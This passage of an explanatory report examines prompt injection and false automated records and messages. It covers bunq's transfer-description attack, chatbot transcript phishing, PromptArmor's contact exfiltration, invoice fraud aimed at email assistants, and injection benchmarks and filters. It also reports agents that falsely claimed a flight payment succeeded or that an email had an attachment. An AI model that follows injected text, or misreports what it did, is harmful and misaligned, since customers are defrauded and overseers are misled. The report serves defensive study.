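A false value misleads anyone who relies on it, but it contains no instructions for a model to follow. Records can also contain whole sentences from outsiders, in fields such as customer notes, delivery instructions and product reviews. In stored injection, someone saves hostile text in a record that a model later reads. For example, a job advertisement made Pedro and colleagues' chatbot deny that there were any jobs.

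The security company Blue41 found the same weakness at bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. The bank's app had an AI assistant that answered customers' questions about their accounts. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test in which the attacker's only action was to send the account holder €0.02. The testers put the injection in the transfer's description, which any sender can add.

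The attack took effect only when the account holder asked the assistant an ordinary question, such as what their recent transactions were. The software then fetched the transactions, including the €0.02 transfer, and passed them to the model. The transfer's description led the model to show the account holder a phishing message disguised as a request from the bank to reconfirm their identity. The message appeared in the bank's own app and could mention real transactions, so the account holder had much less reason to doubt it than an email from a stranger.

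The bank accurately recorded that someone had sent €0.02 and what the sender had written in the description. But the model received a single row that combined facts the bank had established, such as the amount, with words an outsider had chosen. A system of record can thus reliably show whether a payment arrived, but not whether the claims in its description are true. The furniture shop would need to be just as careful with the description field if it gave its model the bank's transaction list to check whether order 4417 was paid.

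Bunq already had safeguards that screened text for attacks. Vissers and Van hamme report that the safeguards caught a crude injection with high confidence but missed a more carefully written one, because the description looked like ordinary transaction data on its own. The description became dangerous only after the software added it to the model's input alongside the customer's question.

Nothing limited how far an outsider's description could influence a message from the bank. Blue41 discussed several options with bunq, including passing fewer untrusted fields to the model, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in the assistant's replies and monitoring for unusual output. The two companies then confirmed that the measures bunq had adopted fixed the vulnerability. The test was a controlled demonstration, but it was carried out on a real bank's assistant, which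 makes it stronger evidence than a test on a purpose-built agent such as Tenable's.

A stored injection can also take effect long after the attack. If the shop copies a hostile email into the customer's file, the copy remains even after someone deletes the email from the inbox, and every model that later reads the file will receive it. Those models may be able to do more than the one that saved the text. A workflow that only files notes might look harmless at first, but the risk grows if the shop later lets another model read those notes and issue refunds. Vissers and Van hamme similarly point out that assistants can mislead customers even with read-only access and can do more damage once they have tools.

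### False confirmations without an attacker

Models also produce false records when nobody is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) is a joint study published in June 2026 by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. It mainly tested whether three models would disclose sensitive information while doing 12 routine office and personal tasks. The researchers also found that agents made claims that did not match their actions.

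One task was to book flights on a website, pay for them and add them to a calendar. After clicking the "Pay" button, the agent needed to take a snapshot, a fresh reading of the page, to see the result. The browser tool's response included a reminder to do so, but the agent waited instead and then said it could see a message confirming the payment. The tool had returned no such message, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form.

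The agent clicked on something else, again took no snapshot, and said it could see the reservation details. It then created two real Google Calendar events with flight numbers, a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete.

Anyone who opened that calendar would have seen two confirmed flights, with no sign that the agent had never observed a successful payment. The agent could create the events without any check against the booking website. Such a check would catch a false confirmation whether the agent invented it or an attacker supplied it, unless the attacker could also forge the check's result.

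In a smaller example from Baek and colleagues, an agent working on a task about new employees sent a welcome email stating that the staff handbook was attached, although it had attached nothing. Earlier in the run, it had noted that it could not read or attach the file. In other runs of a similar task, agents guessed an employee's email address instead of looking it up.

The reviewers read a tenth of the runs, then searched others for the unusual behaviour they had found. The booking shows that false claims of completion happen, but the reviewers do not give a rate for them.

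An accidental error and an attack can leave the same entry in a table but create different risks. If a model accidentally marks one unpaid order in 1,000 as paid, the shop can estimate its losses from the number of unpaid orders and their average price. An attacker can choose an expensive order and keep sending emails until one works, so the accidental error rate is little help in estimating losses from attacks.

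The orders table contains only the result, so to find out which has happened, the shop needs the email, the model's output and a log of what the software did next. If the email includes an injected instruction or a lie about the payment, the shop can block the sender and look for other orders from the same person. If the email plainly said that the bank transfer would follow next week, the model misread it, and the same mistake could affect any customer's order.

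## Automated messages sent in an organisation's name

A false message reaches someone outside the shop, whereas a false record misleads the people and programs that use the shop's own systems. The recipient of the message cannot look at those systems and has good reason to believe what the shop writes about its own bank account.

### The parts of a message

Every email has a recipient, a named sender, a text, any attachments and an event that triggers it. Either the shop's code or the model can determine each of these.

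| Part | Normal confirmation for order 4417 | What an attacker gains by controlling it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient | The address on the customer's account | Copies of the shop's information, or a way to reach strangers through the shop |
| Sender identity | The shop's orders department | The authority of a particular person or department |
| Content | A statement that €1,240 has arrived | A false statement or a harmful link in the shop's name |
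| Attachments | The customer's invoice | Another customer's documents, or a fake invoice the shop seems to endorse |
| Trigger | The order's status changes to "paid" | A message that goes out too early, or a thousand times |

The recipient is the easiest part of a message to protect when the right address is already on file. Nylas, which makes email tools for developers, recommends checking recipients against an allowlist, a list of permitted recipients, before sending a message. The check has to cover the copy fields too, since an attacker could also receive the information through a blind copy.

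An attacker who controls the content of the shop's messages can do more harm if they also control who receives them. An attacker who can only make the shop send false statements to their own address gets a misleading document to show to other people. If they can also choose the address, they can use the shop to send phishing emails to anyone.

Few developers would let a model choose the sender's name, but an attacker can still choose it by choosing which mailbox to write to. An assistant that works inside the finance director's mailbox, for example, sends everything as the finance director. Attackers can also control attachments indirectly. If code attaches the invoice that matches the order number the model returns, a customer who gets the model to return another customer's order number receives the other customer's invoice.

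The trigger is easy to overlook because it isn't visible in the message. If the code takes the address from the customer's account and uses a fixed template, an outsider can't influence the wording or the recipient. But a false "paid" still triggers the email, so the right customer receives a false confirmation in the shop's own wording.

### What email authentication shows

Mail systems use three standard checks to detect forged senders, but these do not help here. The receiving mail server carries them out using information published by the owner of the domain (the part of an address after the @ sign).

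- **SPF (Sender Policy Framework):** the owner lists the servers that may send email for the domain. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them, using the return address that mail servers exchange during delivery, which the reader normally doesn't see.
- **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail):** the sending system adds a digital signature to the message. The receiving server verifies it with the domain's published key, which shows that the domain's system signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.
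- **DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance):** the receiving server checks that the domain in the visible "From" address matches a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The owner also publishes what should happen to messages that fail.

DMARC therefore combines the other two:

DMARC pass = (SPF pass and SPF domain matches "From") or (DKIM pass and DKIM domain matches "From")

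Every term in that expression is about domains, not the content of the message. Suppose four emails each state that the shop has received €1,240 for order 4417.

| Origin of the email | DMARC result | Is the statement true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger's server, forging the shop's domain | Fail | No |
| A similar-looking domain that the stranger owns | Pass, for the stranger's domain | No |
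| The shop's workflow, after a false "paid" | Pass, for the shop's domain | No |
| The shop's workflow, after a real payment | Pass, for the shop's domain | Yes |

The last two emails both pass authentication because the shop sent both. This makes the false one more convincing, since the recipient's mail program has no reason to show a warning.

Fraudsters can exploit automated messages even when no language model writes them. In June 2026, *Attack spotlight*, a series by the email security company Sublime Security on attacks it has seen, reported a surge in phishing that abused automatic notifications, alerts and receipts. A language model adds to the problem because it can write new sentences for each message, whereas older notification software could only copy an outsider's words into a gap in a template.

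Authentication is more useful for incoming email. A workflow that acts on a customer's request needs to verify that the customer sent it, and a DMARC pass is evidence of the domain it came from. A pass doesn't identify who sent the email, or even show that a person did, because mail servers also send authenticated replies automatically.

### Chatbots that email transcripts

Many customer-service chatbots offer to email people a transcript of their chat. The email comes from the company and contains the whole conversation, including whatever the visitor typed or got the chatbot to write. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes how this lets an outsider send phishing emails through the company. The article is an account of De Ceukelaire's talk at the security conference DEF CON 34. Its publisher, Intigriti, runs programmes in which organisations pay researchers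 to report flaws, and De Ceukelaire is one of Intigriti's founding members.

According to the article, most security teams would treat the transcript function alone as a minor observation. It became more serious at one company, whose chatbot also let people continue the conversation by email. The chatbot accepted the visible "From" address without checking that the message came from that domain, so De Ceukelaire could write to it as if from a victim's address. The chatbot then sent the victim a phishing email from the company's real support address. There was also no limit on what an outsider could get the chatbot to send from that address.

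The same weak sender check matters more when a chatbot can act on customers' accounts. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire give the examples of editing a profile, reading billing statements and transferring money. They report that in some instances the attacker could also receive a copy of the chatbot's reply, with the victim's confidential data in it. Sending replies only to the address on file would have prevented that, even if the chatbot had accepted the forged sender.

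Authentication does not fully solve this either. The article describes a message for which the mail system authenticated one address while the chatbot looked up the account for another. Each component worked as designed, but the workflow did not require the two addresses to match.

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also give an example in which the attacker's email included an invented earlier reply from the company's support team. The support software displayed it as a real message from a colleague, and the agent took it as approval for a $4,200 refund. As with the fake email thread in Forcepoint's test, the workflow accepted the email's version of the conversation even though the company had a record of what its staff had sent.

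The article names no affected companies and gives no success rates, so it does not establish how common these flaws are. But De Ceukelaire's research earned more than $50,000 in rewards over a few weekends. Companies rarely pay for flaws they don't believe are real, so at least some of these probably existed in deployed systems.

### A sales workflow that emailed customer records

A recipient check is of little use when a workflow's purpose is to write to strangers. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP* describes an attack on such a workflow. PromptArmor, a company that monitors the risks of AI products, built the workflow a week after the release of Agent Builder, an OpenAI tool for assembling workflows with little or no programming.

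The workflow ran three agents in sequence. One read what potential customers had entered in a web form, and another fetched recent contacts from Salesforce, where the hypothetical company kept its customer records. The last received both sets of information and could create new contacts and send personalised emails through Gmail.

PromptArmor entered an injection in the web form. The last agent followed it and emailed the Salesforce contacts to the attacker, signing as a member of the sales team. The workflow existed to send outreach emails to people who filled in the form, so the recipient, sender and trigger were more or less as intended, and only the content was wrong. The workflow lacked a check on which information could go to whom. A person who fills in a sales form has no need to see other customers' records, so the agent writing to that person didn't need them either.

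No employee had to approve the email. PromptArmor deliberately left out that step because it had seen companies build similar workflows without one, and because people automate such work to stop doing it themselves. That is a fair account of why approval steps disappear, but because the step was missing, the test did not measure how reliably an employee would have caught the email.

The testers then added Agent Builder's own safeguard, a step in which another model checks the text for attacks before it reaches the last agent. They used the default settings, in which GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, stops the workflow if it is at least 70 percent confident that the text contains an attack. The safeguard let the injection through. PromptArmor points out that a model that checks for attacks can be fooled in the same way as the model it protects.

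In its written reasoning, the agent that read the form identified the hostile instruction as social engineering and decided not to follow it. But it also reasoned that it could carry on with its normal task of passing the form's contents to the next step, so it passed on the injection word for word. Because that agent could not send email, its refusal gave no protection. In a workflow with several models, resistance to injection matters most in the model that can take the harmful action.

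OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, its guidance for Agent Builder users, already calls prompt injections common and dangerous. PromptArmor lists human approval, structured output and recent models among OpenAI's recommendations, but objects that this leaves the precautions to salespeople and others who may never have heard of prompt injection. PromptArmor's evidence is a single demonstration on models that are now old, with no reported success rate. The design mistake does not depend on the model, though, since any model that can read all the contacts and write to a stranger can send the contacts to that stranger.

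### Invoice fraud with a message for the assistant

Criminals have also begun to aim prompt injection at the email assistants of the companies they defraud. On 26 October 2026, Sublime Security published *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*, by Harley Halsey, Brandon Murphy and Randy Pargman, about a campaign it had observed four days earlier. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) gives the details.

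The emails were written to deceive people, mostly financial controllers. They appeared to come from a co-founder or chief executive of the controller's company and enclosed an invoice for about $88,000 from a real cybersecurity supplier, which the attackers were also impersonating. A fabricated email thread supported the story, and a 10 percent discount that would soon expire gave the controller a reason to hurry.

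The emails also contained an instruction for any AI assistant processing the controller's inbox to forward the email and the invoice, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address within the same company. It did not include a request for the assistant to pay.

Forwarding the email would have changed its sender from an outside address to the financial controller's own mailbox. The forwarded email would have passed authentication for the company's domain and got through an allowlist that permits all addresses inside the company. It might have reached a colleague or a program that processes any invoice the controller sends on. The missing check belongs at the payment stage, where somebody needs to compare the invoice, whoever forwarded it, with a purchase order and the supplier's known bank details before releasing money.

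Sublime observed an attempted attack. Trent does not mention any assistant that carried out the instruction or any company that paid. When Sublime tested the email on several models, some did not mention the instruction, some repeated it in a summary, and some recognised the attack and advised reporting it. These tests do not show what happened in the inboxes that received the campaign.

The campaign closely resembles the conventional one that Microsoft described in September 2026. The emails Microsoft described asked employees to pay nearly $50,000 for a fake ServiceNow invoice and also included an invented conversation. Microsoft detected them between 3 and 5 August, and 87.7 percent went to users in the United States.

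According to Microsoft's report, the fraudsters relied little on forging a domain. They sent the emails through accounts at several commercial email services and put the chief executive's name in the display name, which SPF, DKIM and DMARC do not check. On 31 July, days before the campaign, they had registered a domain resembling ServiceNow's, and they used it for the supplier's side of the correspondence. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had broken into the companies named in the emails.

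Like Trent, Microsoft reports no losses. With more than a million emails, though, even one success in 100,000 would have meant ten payments, or almost half a million dollars. This is only an illustration, but it shows why it makes sense for criminals to add an instruction for assistants before they know whether it works. Adding one takes almost no effort, and the rest of the email may still deceive the employee. The phishing emails in Mascellino's report take the same approach, targeting both recipients and their assistants.

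### When a company must stand by a false statement

Countries' laws differ on who bears the loss when a recipient loses money by acting on a false automated message, and few courts have dealt with language models. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto in November 2022 after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot on Air Canada's website said that customers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards. The airline refused because its policy, set out on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer, did not allow applications after travel.

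Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which in Canadian law requires five things:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It was careless in making the statement.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement.
5. The customer lost money as a result.

The tribunal found all five. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another, because the airline could not explain why customers should trust its bereavement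 page more than its chatbot. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision against Air Canada does not bind other courts, and the airline presented little evidence, so a better-prepared company might have done better. Even so, a company that chooses to communicate with customers through software cannot easily disown the messages they receive.

Two weeks later, the regional court in Kiel, Germany, took a similar view of a business-information website. The site's software had linked an official notice to the wrong company and reported that the company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The court held the operator responsible, even though no employee had made the mistake, because it had deliberately used the software to publish such information. The case concerned a company's reputation rather than a customer's reliance, and the software was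 not a chatbot.

In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled against the radio host Mark Walters in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Walters had sued for defamation over ChatGPT's false statement to a journalist that he stood accused of embezzlement. The court gave several reasons, among them that OpenAI warned users about errors and that the journalist had not believed the statement. This reasoning would be of limited use to the furniture shop. A general-purpose chatbot's statements about a stranger come with warnings, whereas a payment confirmation is a company's statement about its own accounts, sent for the customer to rely on.

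### When the customer engineered the statement

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, found that its ChatGPT-based chatbot would follow their instructions. One of them, Chris Bakke, got it to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar and to describe the offer as legally binding. Bakke typed his instructions into the public chat window, and no code checked the agreed price against the dealer's own. He did not get the car, and no court ruled on whether the dealer had to honour the offer.

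Moffatt and Bakke both had a written statement from a company's chatbot. The difference in what they knew would probably matter most to a court. Moffatt asked an honest question and had no way to tell that the answer was wrong. Bakke had told the chatbot what to say, so he could hardly claim that it had misled him. Such a claim would fail the reasonable reliance part of the five-part test in *Moffatt*, however careless the dealer had been.

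Courts applying contract law reach a similar result by different reasoning. They usually ask whether a reasonable person in the customer's position would have understood the company to be making a serious offer. In *Chwee Kin Keong v. Digilandmall.com*, a Singapore case that ended in 2005, an online shop had accidentally priced printers worth S$3,854 at S$66. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them, and the shop's software automatically confirmed the orders. The courts found that the buyers had known the price was a mistake and held that the contracts were void despite the confirmations.

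A company is still bound by a contract its software made by mistake if the other side did not know about the mistake. In the Singapore case *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led to automated trades at roughly 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them the next day. Because no person had made the individual trades, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the trading program. Most of the judges held that the exchange had no right to reverse the trades, because the programmer had not written the program to exploit someone else's error.

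The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law included a comparable rule in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which countries can adopt as legislation. The model law generally attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system. But the other party cannot rely on an action the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

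An attacker who injects a false confirmation clearly meets the second condition, but the first is less certain. Developers have known about prompt injection since 2022, so a shop that connects customers' emails to its payment statuses may struggle to argue that it could not have expected trouble. The ordinary law on fraud should normally prevent the attacker from profiting from the shop's carelessness. But that carelessness could count heavily against the shop if the person who relied on the message was innocent.

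If the customer in order 4417 has not paid, they still owe the money, whether the false status came from an injection, a lie or the model's own mistake. "We have received €1,240" is a statement about the past, not a promise to supply the dining table without payment. A receipt is generally evidence of payment, and the shop can rebut it with its bank records. The customer's honesty does affect who bears other losses. Suppose the customer believed the confirmation and paid a carrier to collect the table. They might have a claim for that cost if the model had misread a truthful email, but not if they had lied to obtain the confirmation.

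The attacker and the recipient can also be different people. In De Ceukelaire's test, the phishing email reached a customer who had never spoken to the chatbot. That customer would be in much the same position as Moffatt, because the message came from the company's real address and the customer had no way of knowing it was false. Unlike Air Canada, the company could argue that a criminal caused the error, but none of these rulings settles whether that would be enough. Under the test in *Moffatt*, much would depend on whether the company had taken reasonable care against an attack that security agencies and its own suppliers had warned about.

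An organisation that wants to blame a customer for a false message also has to prove what the customer wrote. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but a shop that had deleted the customer's email would have no comparable evidence, and the confirmation it sent would support the customer's version.

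## How often injected text leads to real actions

Published success rates for prompt injection range from 0 to nearly 100 percent. The range reflects differences in the models tested, what researchers counted as a success, and how many attempts they allowed.

### What counts as success

The usual measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts

For order 4417, a study could count any of four outcomes as a success.

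| Outcome | What happens with order 4417 |
| --- | --- |
| Changed text | The model returns "paid" |
| Requested action | The model asks the shop's software to release the dining table |
| Executed action | The software releases the dining table |
| Loss | The shop recovers neither the dining table nor the €1,240 |

The 65.1 percent that Watson and colleagues measured for compliance documents is the rate at which text was changed, not the share of attacks that cost a company money. In the furniture shop's workflow, though, changed text leads to an action because the software doesn't check it first.

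### Two test designs

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark from 2024, simulates an assistant that works with bank accounts, workplace chat, travel bookings and office files. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill. Its 629 security cases each combine one of these tasks with an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) used a later version with 949 cases. Code inspects the simulated accounts and inboxes after each run, so an attack counts as successful only if the assistant carried out the action, though no real money moves. AgentDojo also measures how many ordinary tasks the assistant completes, because an assistant that refused everything would resist every attack but be useless.

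The attack texts in AgentDojo are fixed, which makes results easy to compare, but developers can learn to block those particular texts. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) instead ran a public competition in which 839 participants wrote hostile emails to a simulated email assistant. Participants made 461,640 attempts, containing 208,095 distinct texts. They knew which defence they faced and could try again without penalty. To win, they had to make the assistant send an email with specified content to a specified address.

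The main phase, which ended in February 2025, shows how many attempts fail along the way.

| Stage reached | Emails | Share of all submissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A participant submitted the email | 371,000 | 100% |
| The assistant retrieved it | 362,000 | 98% |
| The defence missed it | 180,000 | 49% |
| The model asked to send an email | 7,200 | 1.9% |
| The address was right | 6,100 | 1.6% |
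| The content was right too | 3,000 | 0.8% |

The model also generated requests to send an email in response to 34,000 of the submissions that the defence had caught. Including those, 11 percent of submissions led to a request, so the competition's success rate could be reported as 11, 1.9 or 0.8 percent, depending on what is counted. Emails that the defence caught produced a request 19 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for those it missed. Participants evidently found it hard to write text that both evaded the defence and triggered a request.

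Success rates per email can make a defence look stronger than it is against an attacker who keeps trying, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also calculated the share of teams that eventually succeeded. In one of the more complex scenarios, teams had to make GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, disclose a figure from another email. Of the teams that tried, 60 percent got past a text classifier (a program trained to recognise attacks) and 17 percent got past all the defences combined. In a second phase with stronger defences, no team got past all of them combined on that model.

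### Results for recent models

The newest models resist injection far better than those in the competition. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's system card (a developer's published test report) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where the model operated a web browser. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, from September, also resists indirect injection better than its predecessor, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

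A model's score in one setting does not reliably predict its score in another. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 percent without additional safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

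In *Where You Inject Matters* (October 2026), Guo, Liu and colleagues compared eight models using one fixed attack text. They counted only runs in which the model had read the text, and used code to check whether the attacker's goal had been achieved.

| Model | Office workflows | Tasks adapted from AgentDojo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.6% | 0.0% |
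| GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 43.6% |

GPT-5-mini had a perfect score on the AgentDojo tasks, but more than one in five attacks on it succeeded in office work, so a company that chose it for that score would have been badly misled. A recent release date doesn't guarantee resistance to attacks either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than other models released in 2026. The study did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Argon.

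The zeros also make further progress hard to measure, because the fixed text in this study left almost no room for improvement. OpenAI could measure an improvement over a GPT-5.6 model only because some attacks on the older model still worked. Attackers who revise their text after each failure have also repeatedly got past defences that stopped nearly everything on a fixed list.

### The same text in different places

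Guo and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the location of an injection matters. They put the same text in 36 places that a model would read while working.

The office workflows used four common programs: GitHub for reviewing code, Slack for team chat, Confluence for shared documents and Jira for tracking tasks. The attacker had five possible goals. One was to put a false explanation of an incident into Jira and Confluence, blaming a named engineer. Another was to spread a phishing notice through the company's own summaries. These are the success rates for GPT-5.4:

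| Attacker's goal | Text in GitHub | Text in Slack | Text in Confluence | Text in Jira |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread a phishing notice | 23% | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| Record a false explanation | 3% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Delete database records | 0% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Close a task without approval and invite an outsider | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Disclose the results of a database query | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

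The model was much more likely to pass on a notice than to delete or disclose data. This is a problem for workflows that write records and messages, because copying a notice into a summary looks like part of the task.

To test whether reading order explained the difference between places, the researchers ran one task in all 24 possible orders, 1,440 runs in total. Success rates were 6.9 percent for Slack, 5.8 for GitHub, 4.1 for Confluence and 1.4 for Jira. Reading order made less difference than place. With so few successes, the ranking of Slack, GitHub and Confluence could easily be chance, but Jira's lower rate is less likely to be.

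In the AgentDojo tasks, GPT-4o followed injections in emails 19 to 36 percent of the time, depending on the setting. The range was 38 to 48 percent for a category that combined local files with the descriptions of incoming bank transfers. An organisation that moves its model from emails to bank data therefore can't assume that the text there is safer. The ranking of sources also differs between models. GPT-4o was most susceptible to web pages, files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to shared documents and calendar entries.

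Guo and colleagues also examined failed injections. In the AgentDojo tasks, GPT-5.4 ignored the injected text in about two-thirds of the failures and flagged or rejected it in the rest. GPT-4o flagged or rejected it in fewer than 1 percent of its failures. If the shop counted only the attacks its model reported, it would therefore miss most of the failed ones, and a lack of warnings would be weak evidence that no one was trying.

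### Dishonest charges

A model that controls money can also lose it without any injection. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (November 2026), Chen, Hsieh and Fu gave 12 models a small budget to buy financial data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The models paid in a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and the payments went through on a public network, which makes this one of the few tests of executed payments.

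In 960 runs of 80 payment tasks, the models failed 175 times, and 119 of those failures involved a payment or budget error. Dishonest sellers mostly asked for a second payment for data the model had already bought or quoted more than their listed price. The models paid again in 52 of 108 cases, and the higher quotes worked in 60 of 343.

Neither method needs a prompt injection. A second bill contains no injected instruction for a filter to find, and neither does the customer's lie about having paid for order 4417. But the buyer's receipts would reveal the duplicate charge.

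Results varied widely between models. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment or budget error. GPT-6 Astra completed all 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers, and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna completed two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay twice, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed to all nine.

A model that makes a payment error can still spend less than one that avoids it. In one pair of runs, a seller asked both Claude models to pay another $0.001 for a document they already had. Sonnet paid, and spent $0.013 in total. Opus refused but bought the document again from a different seller for $0.010, bringing its total to $0.022. The benchmark passed Opus and failed Sonnet. Failing Sonnet makes sense as a test of judgement, because the same mistake with a €1,240 invoice would be expensive.

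The benchmark's estimates of wasted money also call for caution. Chen and colleagues estimate that Claude Fable 5.2 wasted $21.00 of every $100, the least of the 12 models. Of that, $19.60 was due to incomplete answers to research questions, and none was due to payment or budget errors. The researchers ran each model only once per task. They also work for BlockRun, which sells access to models through the service they used for the test.

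### Filters

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained to remove the suspicious part of a message and pass on the rest, rather than block the whole message. It receives the user's task along with the outside material, so it can keep instructions that belong to the task, such as items on a to-do list. Across three benchmarks, the filter reduced the average attack success rate from over 40 percent to 2.2 percent, while the main model's usefulness fell by about 1 percent. The researchers did not test attacks refined by automated optimisation, which are stronger but harder to carry out against commercial models.

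Bhagwatkar and colleagues got an even better score without training anything. They asked an ordinary model to rewrite the result of each tool call, leaving out any suspected injection. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate for GPT-4o fell from 57.7 percent to zero. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 74 percent of ordinary tasks with the filter, down from 83 percent without it. Because such a simple filter could get a perfect score, the researchers concluded that the benchmarks were too weak to tell good defences apart.

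They also found mistakes in how the benchmarks counted success:

- **AgentDojo** sometimes replaced information that the task needed, such as the amount on a bill, with the injection. The model then failed the task even if it resisted the attack. After the researchers corrected this and some overly strict scoring rules, GPT-4o completed 72 percent of tasks under attack instead of 61 percent.
- **Agent Security Bench** added the attacker's functions to those the model had chosen, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the model could choose for itself, the success rate fell from 73.6 to 9.3 percent.
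- **InjecAgent** did not measure usefulness at all, so a filter that deleted every message would have received a perfect score.

Measuring only how often attacks succeed risks rewarding a useless filter. On another benchmark, τ-bench, an attack detector reduced the attack success rate to zero but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 52 to 7 percent.

Injected instructions are particularly hard to filter out of business email because legitimate emails are also full of instructions. When Abdelnabi and colleagues reran their defences on emails that had triggered the sending function, an updated text classifier caught 68 percent of those from the main phase and 49 percent of those from the second phase. A language model instructed to look for attacks caught 99.4 and 96.5 percent, respectively.

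False alarms can be a bigger practical problem than missed attacks. For the competition, the researchers set their classifiers to flag fewer than 5 percent of ordinary emails. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 messages a month and 10 are attacks. A filter that caught all 10 but also flagged 5 percent of the rest would hold back about 500 legitimate messages. Only about 1 in 51 flagged messages would be an attack, so an employee checking them might soon stop looking carefully.

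### Model training

Training is probably a large part of why injections now succeed less often, although developers change too many other things between models for outsiders to isolate its effect. In Guo and colleagues' AgentDojo tasks, the same injected text that worked on GPT-4o 43.6 percent of the time never worked on GPT-5.6 or the two Claude models.

Some of that progress may come from models recognising familiar wording, as Ye and colleagues' work suggests. On existing benchmarks, fewer than 5 percent of attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their competition, 32 percent succeeded against it. Against GPT-5, 22.8 percent succeeded, compared with at most 0.2 percent on earlier agent benchmarks. The competition emails were more varied and often read like normal correspondence.

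The researchers later had a model write 500 new attacks based on patterns in the successful emails, and they did not revise any that failed. Ninety (18 percent) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten (2 percent) on GPT-5.2. The smaller model's higher rate matters for automated workflows because a company that processes thousands of emails has good reason to choose a cheap model.

### Attacks observed in use

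Laboratory tests show what an attack could do, but not how often attackers try it or victims lose money. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in mid-2026, describes two campaigns that the security company found on public websites.

A website posing as documentation for a programming tool contained text telling AI agents to buy a $3 licence, by card or by sending cryptocurrency to the attacker. Zscaler built an agent with a browser, simulated payments and no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models. Four of them paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

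It is unknown whether any real agent paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, none of the payments matched the small amount the website requested. Even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent paid, because the website also tried to deceive human developers. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attackers may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

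The other campaign used a website impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed models to treat it as the official site. Zscaler found that none of the 26 models did so when they also had the real site to compare. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 treated the fake as official in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

At least one public record already overstates these findings. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's own report contains no such losses, and the entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated. Anyone estimating damage by counting database entries would include this one as a confirmed theft.

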